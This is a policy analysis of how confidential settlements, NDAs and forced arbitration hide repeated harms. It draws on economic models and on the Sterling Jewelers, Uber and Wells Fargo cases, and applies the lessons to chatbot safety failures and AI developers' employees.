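In 85 percent of the cases in which Reuters found sealed health and safety information, the judge gave no explanation for the secrecy. Judges are supposed to weigh the public's interest before they seal court records, so the legal standards may protect the public much less than their wording suggests. If both sides want a document sealed and no outsider objects, a busy judge has little reason to refuse.

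## Why both sides accept secrecy and what it costs others

Both sides must agree to a confidential settlement. The company wants to avoid further claims, and the injured person often needs money more than publicity. Both can gain because much of the harm from secrecy falls on people outside the deal.

### The price of silence

A simple model shows how much a company would pay for silence. Suppose that n more people will suffer the same injury as the first claimant, and that each successful claim costs the company S. A later victim brings a successful claim with probability q₀ if the first case stays secret and q₁ if it becomes public. The company therefore expects later claims to cost nq₀S under secrecy and nq₁S under openness. Silence is worth up to the difference:

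n(q₁ − q₀)S

The first claimant sells if the price is higher than the value of speaking, which might include the satisfaction of warning others.

Suppose that 200 more users will be injured at the invented company that loosened its chatbot's fasting safeguard. Each successful claim costs the company $500,000, and the chance that an injured user makes one is 5 percent under secrecy and 30 percent under openness. These numbers are illustrative.

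| | First case secret | First case public |
|---|---|---|
| Later victims with a successful claim | 10 | 60 |
| Cost of their claims | $5 million | $30 million |
| Net gain from a $10 million fix that prevents all 200 injuries | −$5 million | $20 million |

Silence is worth up to $25 million to this company. If the first claimant would stay quiet for $1 million, any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. But 50 later victims go without compensation they would otherwise have received. Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders a negative externality, and *Welfare v. Consent* (2021) applies the term to NDAs that keep information from other victims of harassment.

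The bottom row of the table shows how secrecy affects safety. Under openness, a $10 million repair to the safeguard saves $30 million in claims, so the company makes it. Under secrecy, the repair saves only $5 million, so a company that considers only its legal costs does not make it. Secrecy changes the decision for any repair that costs between $5 million and $30 million.

If the company can still repair the safeguard when it negotiates with the first claimant, it won't pay $25 million for silence. If it buys silence and skips the repair, it also has to pay $5 million in later claims, so the repair costs less overall once the claimant demands more than $5 million. The company would therefore refuse a $6 million demand and repair the safeguard, but it would pay a $4 million demand and leave the safeguard as it is, and 200 people would be hurt.

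Companies can buy employees' silence for much less, because employees usually sign before anyone knows what it is worth. An engineer could ask for millions to keep quiet after writing a damaging memo, but has nothing to bargain with when accepting an NDA on the first day of a job.

### Who pays the hush money

The model assumes that publicity brings more claims. One reason is that injured people often blame something else, as when a user with an eating disorder might blame the illness rather than the chatbot. Others suspect the product but don't want to complain alone. Tuck School of Business' *Game Theory and the #MeToo Movement* describes a model by the economists Ing-Haw Cheng and Alice Hsiaw in which victims of sexual misconduct hold back from reporting it because they are unsure whether others will. Rotman School of Management's *Game theory shows why sexual misconduct is underreported*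 says Cheng and Hsiaw found that underreporting is worst when misconduct is widespread.

*Hush Money* (1999), by the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, analyzes what happens when an early claimant can sell secrecy. In the model, the company knows how strong the claimant's case is and whether a later victim exists, while the claimant knows only the odds. The claimant names one price for an open settlement and another for a confidential one, and the company picks one or goes to trial. A trial is certain to alert the later victim, an open settlement is less likely to, and a confidential settlement is the least likely to.

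Suppose a single later victim could bring a claim that would cost the company V. If the probability of that claim is γ₁ after an open settlement and γ₀ after a confidential one, the earlier formula implies that the company will pay up to (γ₁ − γ₀)V extra for secrecy. In some versions of the model, a company that expects another victim pays for secrecy, and a company that expects none settles openly if its defense is weak or goes to trial if its defense is strong.

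The early claimant always prefers that secrecy be an option, and the later victim never does. The hush money comes partly from compensation the later victim loses, partly from avoided trial costs, and partly from the claimant's ability to use the two prices to find out how much the company can pay. Because of that last source, a company is sometimes worse off when the law allows secrecy.

Daughety and Reinganum found that allowing secrecy could make a company less careful, more careful or neither, depending on the odds, and they did not conclude that the law should ban confidential settlements. But they left out continuing danger, evidence that victims might share, and any wish for privacy. They also assumed that the company's fault in one case is unrelated to its fault in the next. Their example was a chemical leak at a Xerox plant, which might have caused one neighbor's cancer but not another's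 illness. Xerox paid two families about $4.75 million in a sealed settlement in 1988.

A chatbot company usually gives many users the same model and safeguards, so its fault is likely to be similar from case to case. Daughety and Reinganum's *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (2002) covers this situation, and its results are less favorable to secrecy. Under secrecy, the early claimant gains less than the later one loses, the average company gains, and companies have less reason to invest in safety. Daughety and Reinganum suggest that judges should presume against secrecy when the same fault may have hurt others. Judges could require anyone who wants a settlement sealed to swear that no similar victims exist. The company in the fasting case could not truthfully swear this, because it already has nine other reports.

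In the 2002 model, moderately culpable companies buy secrecy too, so a confidential settlement is weak evidence of serious fault. Outsiders should not read the Character.AI settlements, for example, as a sign that the company was unusually blameworthy.

A judge once put a dollar value on a breach of settlement secrecy. In the 1990s, 178 residents of two North Carolina trailer parks sued the oil company Conoco over gasoline in their drinking water. Conoco settled during the trial, and the court sealed the agreement. A clerk then gave a reporter a copy by mistake, and a newspaper published the main terms. The judge imposed a penalty that reflected how much more future suits would likely cost Conoco, which then faced more than fifty similar claims. An appeals court later reversed the ruling because of procedural errors.

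### When a company would prefer openness

In the fasting example, people keep using the chatbot whether or not the company hides its settlements. Daughety and Reinganum's *Secrecy and Safety* (2005) drops that assumption. A single company sells a product in two periods, and at first nobody knows how safe it is. The company learns this from injuries in the first period and can then keep its technology or pay to replace it. Customers also learn how safe the product is, unless settlements are secret. Secrecy also means that fewer injured people can prove their cases, because they can't share evidence.

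The company keeps its technology if the probability that a customer uses the product without injury is at least

μ − t/(NL)

Here μ is the average safety of a replacement, t is its cost, N is the number of customers, and L is the combined loss to the customer and the company from one injury, including the cost of settling. Secrecy lowers L because fewer injuries lead to settlements, so the company keeps some technology it would have replaced without secrecy. This effect may be small because customers who expect to bear a loss pay less for the product, which passes the loss back to the company.

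Secrecy also makes customers suspicious. A company with a safe product charges more for it, but buyers can't check that it is safe, so some refuse to buy. Safer products therefore sell less, and the average safety of the products sold falls even if secrecy prevents no legal claims.

A company may prefer openness if buyers' suspicion would cost it enough sales. An open company has to pay more claims, replace technology more often, and prove that it isn't hiding settlements, perhaps by hiring an outside auditor. The extra sales can be worth these costs if secrecy would prevent few claims. The more claims secrecy prevents, the less the company will pay to be open. If secrecy prevents enough claims, the company may prefer it even when proving openness costs nothing. A company that wants to be open but finds the proof too expensive should welcome a ban on confidential settlements, because buyers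 would then believe it is open without the company having to pay for proof.

In the 1960s and 1970s, General Electric hired accountants to confirm that it was keeping a promise about its turbine prices, so that others would believe the promise. But Daughety and Reinganum observed in 2005 that few companies, if any, had committed to openness about product injuries.

These conditions seem unlikely to hold for consumer chatbots. In the model, when losses shift from the company to its customers, the customers become warier and openness becomes more valuable. OpenAI's $100 liability cap should have that effect, but only on users who know about it and can imagine what an injury would cost them. A hospital or school system that buys access for thousands of people is better placed to ask for incident records. Neither kind of customer has much reason to consider harm to outsiders, such as the husband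 in the alleged ChatGPT murder plot. Daughety and Reinganum found that when outsiders bear the harm, companies replace dangerous technology too rarely, even under openness.

### Whether claimants should be free to sell silence

Levmore and Fagan (2018), in *Semi-Confidential Settlement in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault Cases*, argue that the price of silence can deter companies. Suppose the first claimant negotiates when it is too late to prevent the 200 injuries, and gets the full $25 million. The company then pays $30 million in total, the same as it would without secrecy, and the courts handle far fewer cases. A company that foresaw this would have made the repair in advance.

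The argument works only if the claimant knows how many others are at risk and the company knows about the danger before the first injury. The company can usually estimate the number at risk much better than the claimant can. If it learns of the danger from the first complaint, it can pay someone $4 million and skip the repair. Levmore and Fagan suggest that in some settings the law should make the parties disclose the substance of a settlement but let them hide the amount. That would be a good compromise for AI safety, because knowing which safeguard failed matters much more to a regulator than knowing what the company paid.

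**Privacy**

Some claimants would stay quiet without extra payment. Ayres (2018), in *Targeting Repeat Offender NDAs*, distinguishes people who want privacy, perhaps because they fear for their job prospects, from people who agree to silence only for a larger payment. He objects that future victims have not agreed in either case. Most respondents to Mitchell's (2024) survey about sexual misconduct settlements would let the two sides bargain over privacy. Their concern depended partly on how much the claimant received and whether the claimant could speak if the accused harassed someone again. A chatbot user may have good reason to hide a name, a diagnosis and intimate chats, but hiding the company's test results does little to protect the user's privacy.

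As a compromise, Ayres would enforce an NDA about sexual misconduct only if the allegations went into escrow. If somebody else complained about the same person, the allegations would go to investigators. Otherwise they would stay sealed. This would work slowly in the fasting example. If only 5 percent of later victims claim, the second complaint would come, on average, from about the twentieth victim after the first. An AI version would also need an agency to receive the allegations.

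**Lower payments**

A claimant who can't sell silence loses the money a company would have paid for it. The Incidental Economist's *Confidentiality in Drug and Medical Device Litigation* makes a similar point about companies that pay extra to keep documents secret. In the fasting example, openness gives later victims $25 million more, but that doesn't help the first claimant pay hospital bills. Bullock and Hersch (2024), in *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution*, warn that employers may also settle less often under a ban, leaving some victims with nothing. Private payments also deter misconduct, so Bullock and Hersch argue that a ban increases deterrence only if enough victims go public. The risk of fewer settlements may be modest, since Engstrom et al. (2025) found that Los Angeles cases kept settling after California restricted secrecy.

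In *Hushing Contracts*, Hoffman and Lampmann (2019) accept that compensation and privacy matter but argue that courts should generally refuse to enforce NDAs about sexual misconduct because of the harm to others. Their argument seems at least as strong for NDAs about a dangerous chatbot, which can injure many more people than one harasser can.

**Imitators**

Publicity can also attract claims from people the product never hurt. If it brought 100 unfounded claims and the company settled each for $50,000 to avoid legal costs, silence would be worth another $5 million. A company with a harmless product would pay for that protection too. Moss (2007) responds in *Illuminating Secrecy* that more public information about settlements would discourage frivolous suits, because everyone would have a better idea of what a real claim is worth. Chat logs should also help a company identify people who never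 had the conversation they describe, though the logs can't establish whether a conversation caused an injury.

**Reputation and leaks**

A company that fears bad publicity has another reason to pay for silence, but it also has a reason to fix the product if it expects the story to come out. The Indisputably blog post *Did You Hear About The Settlement Where…?* describes research by the law professor Ben Depoorter, who found that news of settlements spreads despite NDAs. Lawyers pass much of it to each other, which may help the next claimant but not a regulator.

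Even a partial leak can change a company's decision about whether to make a repair. In the fasting example, the $10 million repair pays for itself once more than 10 percent of later victims bring successful claims. If a public complaint has already raised that share to 25 percent, keeping the remaining evidence secret is worth only $5 million, and the company should make the repair whether or not it settles confidentially. A settlement before anyone sues is therefore much more dangerous to later victims than one reached after a widely reported complaint.

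**Private learning**

A company can learn from complaints that it keeps secret. In the model in *Secrecy and Safety*, a company discovers how dangerous its product is whether or not settlements are confidential, and it still replaces the worst technology when they are. An AI developer might repair a safeguard after a confidential settlement because its staff care about users or the repair is inexpensive. But other developers can't learn from the failure, and outsiders can't check whether the company made the repair.

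**Ways around a ban**

A ban on secrecy might increase it. Moss argues that no ban could effectively cover settlements reached before a lawsuit, so companies would have a reason to settle earlier. Settling earlier would save legal costs but keep the complaint itself off the public record. If the ban covered only NDAs, *Welfare v. Consent* warns, an employer could instead use a non-disparagement clause or forbid the claimant to cooperate with other victims. Moss concludes that a ban would have too many conflicting effects for theory to predict the result, and that economics therefore gives no general reason to reject one.

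## What happened when secrecy was limited in sexual harassment cases

*Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) reports that Congress and sixteen states changed their laws to limit secrecy in sexual harassment cases after the #MeToo movement of 2017, in which many women described harassment by powerful men. Researchers have measured some of the results.

One of those men was the film producer Harvey Weinstein. In 2015 he assaulted Ambra Battilana Gutierrez, who was 22, and she accepted $1 million in return for her silence. He went on to assault many more women, many of whom also signed NDAs.

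### The Sterling Jewelers arbitration

Arbitration can hide repeated misconduct too. Sterling Jewelers, which ran the American chains Kay and Jared, had required all its employees to arbitrate disputes since 1998, according to a blog post by Wolfman. In 2008 more than a dozen women began a group arbitration against the company. About 250 women and men who had worked there gave sworn statements, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Press Herald. They alleged that managers had groped and demeaned female staff and pressed them for sex throughout the late 1990s and 2000s. One former store manager said a district manager had offered her a transfer to a better store in exchange for sex, according to The Daily Record (2017). Sterling disputes the allegations.

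More than 200 women described unwanted sexual advances in sworn statements for an arbitration involving Kay, according to KPBS (2017). Outsiders could not read the statements until February 2017, when the women's lawyers got permission to release more than 1,000 pages of them. The arbitration had begun nine years earlier, and some of the events had happened almost twenty years earlier. A woman applying for a job at Kay in 2012 could not find out what her future colleagues had already sworn to.

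The women's claims in the arbitration were about discrimination in pay and promotion, not harassment, as National Jeweler's *Unsealed Documents Paint Troubling Portrait of Sterling* (2017) points out. Their statements were evidence of how Sterling treated women, and the lawyers had a reason to collect hundreds of them because the case covered a large group. Under a class waiver, probably nobody would have gathered 250 accounts in one place.

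The EEOC sued Sterling in open court in 2008, also over pay and promotion, and settled in 2017. So a federal agency was suing the company throughout the time the public knew nothing of the harassment statements. In 2022, Sterling's parent company agreed to pay $175 million to end the arbitration, which by then covered about 68,000 women.

### What the new laws changed

The reforms deal with different contracts, and each leaves some secrecy in place.

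| Law | What it overrides | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act (federal, March 2022) | Predispute arbitration agreements and class waivers, if the claimant prefers court | Arbitration that the claimant chooses, and confidential settlements |
| Speak Out Act (federal, December 2022) | NDAs and non-disparagement clauses about sexual harassment or assault, if the person signed before the dispute | Secrecy clauses in settlements |
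| STAND Act (California, 2018) | Settlement terms that hide the facts of a sexual assault, sexual harassment or sex discrimination claim | Secrecy about the amount, about the claimant's identity if the claimant asks, and about claims settled before anyone files them |
| Silenced No More Act (California, 2021) | The same kind of terms in cases about race, age, disability and other characteristics | The same three kinds of secrecy |

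Suppose an employee signs an NDA on the first day of a job and a manager later harasses her. The Speak Out Act lets her talk about it despite the NDA. If she then complains and accepts a settlement with a new secrecy clause, the Act does not override that clause. California's laws would, but only if she had filed a claim with a court or a government agency before settling.

Congress had also tried a tax penalty. Since 2017, companies have been unable to deduct a sexual harassment settlement from their taxable income if it includes an NDA. Some lawyers doubt this has much effect, because the two sides can state in the agreement that none of the money is for harassment.

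Only "the person alleging" the harassment can use the arbitration act to avoid arbitration, and a judge, not an arbitrator, decides whether it applies. In *Johnson v. Everyrealm* (2023), a federal judge in New York kept an employee's whole case in court, including claims of race and pay discrimination, because the Act refers to a "case" and not only to the harassment claim. In a companion case against the same company, the judge found the harassment claim too weak to proceed, so the Act did not apply. Other federal judges have sent wage claims to arbitration when they were unrelated to the harassment. A federal appeals court held in *Olivieri v. Stifel* (2024) that the Act can cover harassment that began before March 2022 if it continued afterwards.

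Under the *Johnson* reading, an AI safety dispute could occasionally reach open court. If a developer punished a researcher for objecting to a skipped test, and a manager had also sexually harassed her, she might be able to bring both claims before a judge. Under OpenAI's terms, a colleague who was punished for the same objection but not harassed would normally still have to arbitrate.

No study seems to have isolated the arbitration act's effect on the number of lawsuits or settlements. The act took effect in every state at once, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison, and the courts were still recovering from the pandemic. State laws on NDAs offer better evidence, because they took effect at different times and many states had none.

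### What workers disclosed after states limited NDAs

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examined three state laws on employment contracts, separate from California's settlement laws. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. California's law was the broadest because it covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to NDAs that people had already signed.

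The researchers used about 3.65 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. Because they did not know which reviewers had signed an NDA, they used a survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in 15 industries. The estimates ranged from 41 percent of workers in construction to 70 percent in professional services.

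If NDAs had been suppressing complaints, reviews should have become more negative after the laws, mostly in industries with many NDAs and only in the three states. The researchers tested for all three patterns together using a method called triple differences, which removes the effect of anything that changed equally across all industries in a state, such as new rules on harassment training.

Average ratings fell by about 5 percent. Reviewers wrote 8 percent more about the disadvantages of their jobs and no more about the advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying, which appeared in about 1.9 percent of reviews, rose by 22 percent. Reviewers also became about 20 percent less likely to hide details, such as their job title, that make a review more useful to readers. In the version published in 2026, ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, according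 to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The 2022 estimate was that ratings would fall by 0.27 stars more in an industry where everyone had an NDA than in one where nobody did. The 5 percent figure comes from multiplying that by 0.6, roughly the average share of workers with NDAs. But no industry was close to having no NDAs, and the estimated difference between construction and professional services is only 0.08 stars, or about 2 percent of the average rating. In a simpler comparison of industries with many NDAs across states, ratings fell by 1.2 percent.

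Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 percent of the changes to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed. Workers who never read the laws may still have heard that they were now free to speak. A legislature that wants employees of AI developers to use a new right may therefore have to publicize it.

Glassdoor reviews mainly inform job seekers, but the study also found signs that workers filed more complaints with the EEOC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, affected companies received more news coverage than others, and its tone became more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with many employees and a high media profile, which describes the largest AI developers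 better than a small startup.

More disclosure improves safety only if somebody fixes the problem. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, report that workplace safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that employers filled vacancies faster. The paper is an early draft, so the result may change, but it is the most direct evidence here that employers respond when they can no longer stop staff from talking.

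### Uber's incident reports

Uber used to require passengers to arbitrate claims of sexual assault by drivers. In April 2018, CNN reported that it had found 103 Uber drivers accused of sexually assaulting or abusing passengers in the previous four years. Two weeks later, Uber said that passengers, drivers and employees could take individual claims of sexual assault or harassment to court, or settle them without promising to keep quiet about what had happened. It still barred class actions, but it promised to publish a safety report.

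Uber's first report, in December 2019, counted 5,981 serious sexual assaults reported on American trips in 2017 and 2018. The next two counted 3,824 for 2019 and 2020 and 2,717 for 2021 and 2022, bringing the six-year total to 12,522. Uber sorted sexual misconduct into 21 categories and published figures for only the five it considered most serious.

Passengers were meanwhile suing Uber, and in October 2023 a panel of federal judges assigned the federal cases to Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco. California's state courts coordinated many others. Uber's terms prohibited users from taking part in coordinated cases, but in 2024 Breyer refused to enforce that clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers could therefore share the work of demanding company-wide records. That work would have been hard to justify for one passenger's claim.

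The New York Times' *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (August 2025) cited court records showing that passengers and drivers had reported sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 American trips between 2017 and 2022. That is one report every eight minutes, and about 32 times the total in Uber's safety reports. The records came from the lawsuits, but accounts differ on whether they were still sealed. In a letter to Uber, Representative Debbie Dingell (2026) calls them sealed, while Straight Arrow News' *Court filings cite 400K sexual misconduct reports; Uber defends safety record* says they were newly unsealed.

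The two totals measure different things. Uber's head of safety for the Americas told The New York Times that about 75 percent of the 400,181 reports were "less serious", a group that includes comments to passengers. A report also doesn't prove that an incident happened, and the reports cover a small fraction of Uber's trips. But even if Uber's 75 percent is right, about 100,000 of the reports were more serious, eight times as many as the company had published. Readers of the safety reports could see that Uber had counted only five categories, but not how many reports it had left out.

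**How much the arbitration change caused**

The larger number probably would not have come out by 2025 if Uber had not changed its arbitration policy. Uber could have tried to send most claims about rides before March 2022 to arbitration, since the federal act covers only later disputes. In arbitration, a single passenger would have had little chance of getting six years of national records.

Uber's change to its arbitration policy was not enough on its own to bring about disclosure. Disclosure also took seven years, thousands of claims, a judge willing to let the plaintiffs work together, and reporters who looked at the records. Uber released the safety reports because of a separate promise, which it could have made while keeping arbitration. Press coverage seems to have prompted both the policy change and the promise. Because this is a single company with no comparison, nobody can say how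 much of the disclosure resulted from the arbitration policy.

It is also unclear whether the disclosures made rides safer. Uber cites a 44 percent drop in serious assault reports, better matching of drivers and riders, and stricter screening, according to Straight Arrow News. But that period includes the pandemic, and the court records indicate that reports of all kinds have increased since 2022. Uber had not published figures for those years when the Times article appeared.

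The trials have had mixed results. In September 2025 a California jury found Uber negligent but decided that its negligence was not a substantial cause of the passenger's harm. In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona ordered the company to pay another passenger $8.5 million. The company-wide count may matter more to regulators than either verdict, because it does not depend on who was to blame for a particular assault.

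### Whether limits on secrecy hurt claimants

Critics of California's STAND Act predicted that companies would stop settling if they could not buy silence. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with 262,553 civil cases filed in Los Angeles between January 2018 and July 2022. They used machine learning to find the cases the law covered, then compared them with other employment cases before and after it took effect in January 2019.

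Court files rarely show whether a case settled, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. If companies refused to settle, cases should have lasted longer and produced more filings.

| Measure | Before the law | Estimated change in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| New covered cases per month | About 90 | 7 to 11 fewer |
| Share of cases lasting at least 18 months | 40 percent | No real change, or 5 percentage points more |
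| Docket entries per case in the first 18 months | 43.5 | About 2 fewer, which could be chance |

The estimates are given as ranges because they depend on which cases are used for comparison. None of the changes resembles the collapse in settlements that critics feared. Stanford Law School (2026) summarizes the effect on litigation as "not much". That is fair for docket activity but slightly understates the effect on duration, which rose 14 percent by the higher estimate.

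The duration result is also the weakest. Covered cases and other employment cases were already following different trends in 2018, so the later difference may have little to do with the law. The pandemic then delayed many cases in the sample. The study also could not include complaints that companies settled before anyone filed. If companies began settling earlier to keep complaints secret, as Moss predicted, that could explain some of the missing 7 to 11 cases a month.

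The researchers also interviewed 22 lawyers. Of the 15 who gave a clear answer on settlement amounts, 14 said the law had not reduced them. The other, a defense lawyer, thought it had reduced them in perhaps 10 percent of cases. Several plaintiffs' lawyers said payments had risen, but mostly attributed this to larger jury verdicts and #MeToo. Lawyers on both sides know well what cases settle for, but they have no record of what a claimant would have received without the law. Some lawyers also said that companies still include void NDAs in settlements, which may keep some claimants quiet anyway.

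New Mexico's results look worse for claimants. The state banned NDAs in harassment and discrimination settlements without changing its other harassment laws, which makes the ban's effect easier to isolate. Bullock and Hersch estimate that harassment filings in federal court rose by 12 to 30 percent. The settlement rate fell by about 14 percentage points in those cases and by 34 points in employment arbitrations.

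But New Mexico is small, and the 12 to 30 percent increase amounts to only 0.7 to 1.8 extra cases a month. Engstrom and colleagues found only 17 employment arbitrations there between October 2017 and December 2021, so a handful of cases could account for the 34-point fall, and some of those may not have involved harassment. The Los Angeles study deserves more weight, and it suggests that a limited ban does not stop most companies from settling. Neither study rules out that people with weak claims, or those who most need a quick payment, are worse off.

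**Costs for other women**

The law can also affect people who never make a claim. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, followed more than 50,000 American startups from 2014 to 2022. After a state weakened NDAs about harassment, startups based there hired about 8 percent fewer women a year than startups in other states. The drop was largest for junior women and in small or male-dominated companies. The same startups hired women outside their home state at an unchanged rate, which suggests that the law caused the drop, rather than a general change at the companies.

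The federal Speak Out Act had a similar effect, with a fall of 14 to 15 percent in states that had not already passed their own laws. Chen and colleagues think that startups avoided hiring women because they saw women as a legal risk, though they can't fully exclude that women became less willing to work at startups. But the affected companies also promoted more women to management, and more male managers left, often for jobs with lower pay and seniority. The laws may therefore have removed some harassers while making it harder for women to get hired.

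**Privacy**

Gloria Allred, a lawyer who has represented many victims, argues that victims may not want relatives, colleagues or future employers to know what happened. California's law lets a claimant hide their identity in the settlement. This protects claimants less if they have already sued under their own name, because the complaint is public.

Others find the silence harmful. Lawyers described clients' great relief at being free to talk about their own lives, which Engstrom and colleagues call a "liberation effect". This evidence comes from interviews with lawyers, not from a survey of clients. Some agreements have been extreme. In Britain in 1998, Weinstein's assistant Zelda Perkins accepted a £125,000 settlement after a colleague said Weinstein had tried to rape her. Perkins could not keep a copy of the agreement, and she needed the company's consent before seeing a doctor about what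 had happened. She broke the agreement in 2017 and began campaigning for reform.

Ireland has tried to protect both groups. Under a law in force since November 2024, an employer may not make an NDA about harassment or discrimination unless the employee asks for one. The employer must pay for independent legal advice, and the employee has 14 days to withdraw. Even under such an NDA, the employee can talk to the police, a doctor or a lawyer, among others. An employer could pressure someone into asking for an NDA, so the protection depends largely on the legal advice.

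The United Kingdom has restricted secrecy clauses in stages. Since October 2025, a contract in England and Wales cannot stop a crime victim from telling the police, a lawyer, a regulator, a support service or close family about the crime. The 2024 act that created this rule did not protect a victim who talked to a reporter. The Employment Rights Act 2025 goes further by voiding terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, but it left ministers to decide which agreements to exempt.

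These laws are too recent to show whether employers settle less often or pay less. Ireland and the United Kingdom are useful models for protecting privacy, but the only real measurements so far come from the American studies.

### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

The results on NDAs are the easiest to apply to AI developers. An AI engineer who fears a lawsuit has much the same reason to stay silent as a worker who wants to report harassment, and usually has more money at stake. A law that freed AI employees to talk about safety would probably lead some to say more to regulators and reporters, as well as on review sites. The increase could be smaller than in harassment cases, though, because a description of a failed test may contain trade secrets that NDAs can still protect.

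The startup study also suggests that if a new law made safety complaints more costly for developers, some might avoid hiring people who had criticized a previous employer. Nobody has measured this. Top researchers are hard to replace, which might discourage developers from rejecting them, but a small company could probably do it without anyone noticing.

Uber is the closest parallel for users harmed by chatbots. Both Uber and a chatbot company receive reports from millions of customers, decide which ones count as serious, and hold the only complete record. A chatbot company could publish an accurate count of confirmed suicides and still leave out thousands of conversations that its systems had flagged. Outsiders would need the total number of flagged conversations and the company's definitions to interpret that count.

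Unlike assault victims, people harmed by an AI system may not know what caused the harm. A passenger assaulted by a driver knows what happened and who did it, but the user in the fasting example may blame the eating disorder instead of the chatbot. Ending forced arbitration would not give that user a reason to suspect the company. Lawsuits would therefore probably reveal fewer AI failures than assaults, even if the courts were equally open to both.

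Some safety failures have no victim while someone can still prevent the harm. If a developer skips testing a model for hacking ability and nothing goes wrong for a year, no user has a claim to bring in court or arbitration. The people who know about the skipped test are the researcher who objected and the manager who overruled the objection. A law modeled on the 2022 arbitration act would help the researcher only after the company had retaliated, whereas a limit on NDAs could let the researcher speak before the model is released.

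## What consumer and product-safety cases show

A bank customer who finds a strange fee, or a family whose daughter's car skidded off the road, may not know that thousands of other people have the same problem. The same can be true of someone harmed by a chatbot, so consumer and product cases are a closer comparison than harassment cases.

### Wells Fargo's fake accounts

For years, branch employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts for customers without their permission. Managers set daily sales quotas and threatened to fire people who missed them. When the fraud became a national scandal in 2016, critics blamed arbitration for hiding it. *Did Arbitration Clauses Help Wells Fargo Get Away With Account Opening Frauds*, a blog post by the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes an opinion article that makes this argument, though the dates support only part of it.

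| Date | Courts and press | The bank's main federal regulator |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | | Asks the bank about 700 whistleblower complaints |
| September 2013 | David Douglas sues, and the bank later asks for arbitration | |
| October and December 2013 | The Los Angeles Times reports on the fake accounts | |
| January 2014 | | Hears that the bank fired 30 people, and plans a review for the next fiscal year |
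| May 2015 | The City of Los Angeles sues | Begins a bank-wide review of sales practices |
| September 2015 | A judge sends a proposed class action to arbitration | |
| September 2016 | The city settles for $50 million | Fines the bank $35 million |

Douglas said that Wells Fargo staff had forged his signature, opened at least eight accounts in his name and invented businesses for him, including a landscaping company. His complaint also alleged that employees did this routinely to meet quotas, as Courthouse News' *Man Complains of Forgery at Wells Fargo* reported. So the fraud and its likely cause were already on the public record. Douglas's lawyers argued that a clause in his genuine account should not cover the fake ones, but the judge held that it did, according to Public Citizen.

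Shahriar Jabbari and Kaylee Heffelfinger tried to bring a class action against their bank in 2015. Jabbari said he had found seven accounts that he never authorized. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in his *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Compel Arbitration* (2015) that the customers' contracts let an arbitrator decide which disputes the arbitration clause covered. He could keep the case only if the bank's argument for arbitration was "wholly groundless". He sent the case to arbitration because staff had allegedly used information from the customers' real accounts to open the fake ones, so the bank's argument met that low standard.

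Two of the accounts had appeared in Heffelfinger's name weeks before she opened one herself. Judge Chhabria sent that dispute to arbitration too, because Heffelfinger might already have given the branch her details. The customers planned to appeal but settled first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Wells Fargo exploited a binding arbitration clause to deflect customers’ fraud* (2016). In 2019, the Supreme Court abolished the "wholly groundless" exception, which had let some courts refuse to send a dispute to an arbitrator when the argument for arbitration was baseless.

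Meanwhile the fraud continued. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. sues Wells Fargo, alleging ‘unlawful and fraudulent conduct’* (2015) reports that dozens of employees and customers contacted the newspaper after its December 2013 story, and that complaints were still coming in when the city sued. One shopkeeper, Frank Ahn, said he kept canceling accounts and at one point had ten.

In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fined Wells Fargo another $100 million, which brought the total to $185 million. The bank estimated that its staff had opened more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorized (CFPB, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*, 2016). It later raised the estimate to 3.5 million for January 2009 to September 2016 (Wells Fargo, 2017). That count probably includes some accounts that customers had authorized, and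 the bank did not say how many were opened after either court order.

### How much of the delay came from arbitration

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, knew of a problem more than three and a half years before Douglas sued. In January 2010, its examiners asked the head of Wells Fargo's branch business about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the bonus scheme. She replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that the examiners investigated further or asked the bank to analyze the risks.

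The OCC had other chances to investigate. For 2011, it planned a 66-day review of ordinary employees' pay, but replaced it with a 20-day review of how the bank audited pay. In 2013 it examined the branches for unfair practices but did not test any of the employees' allegations. It concluded that nothing in the bonus scheme encouraged aggressive selling.

In the Treasury inspector general's audit *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), examiners gave several explanations for not acting sooner on sales misconduct at Wells Fargo. They said that they were short of staff, that deposit accounts had never brought down a bank, and that Wells Fargo had a good reputation. They also thought that 30 dismissals meant little in a workforce of about 200,000. The OCC later alleged that the branch business had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year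 for sales misconduct. The regulator was slow, but the bank also gave it misleading information. Wells Fargo admitted in 2020 that some of its leaders had played down the problem during the February and May 2015 examinations.

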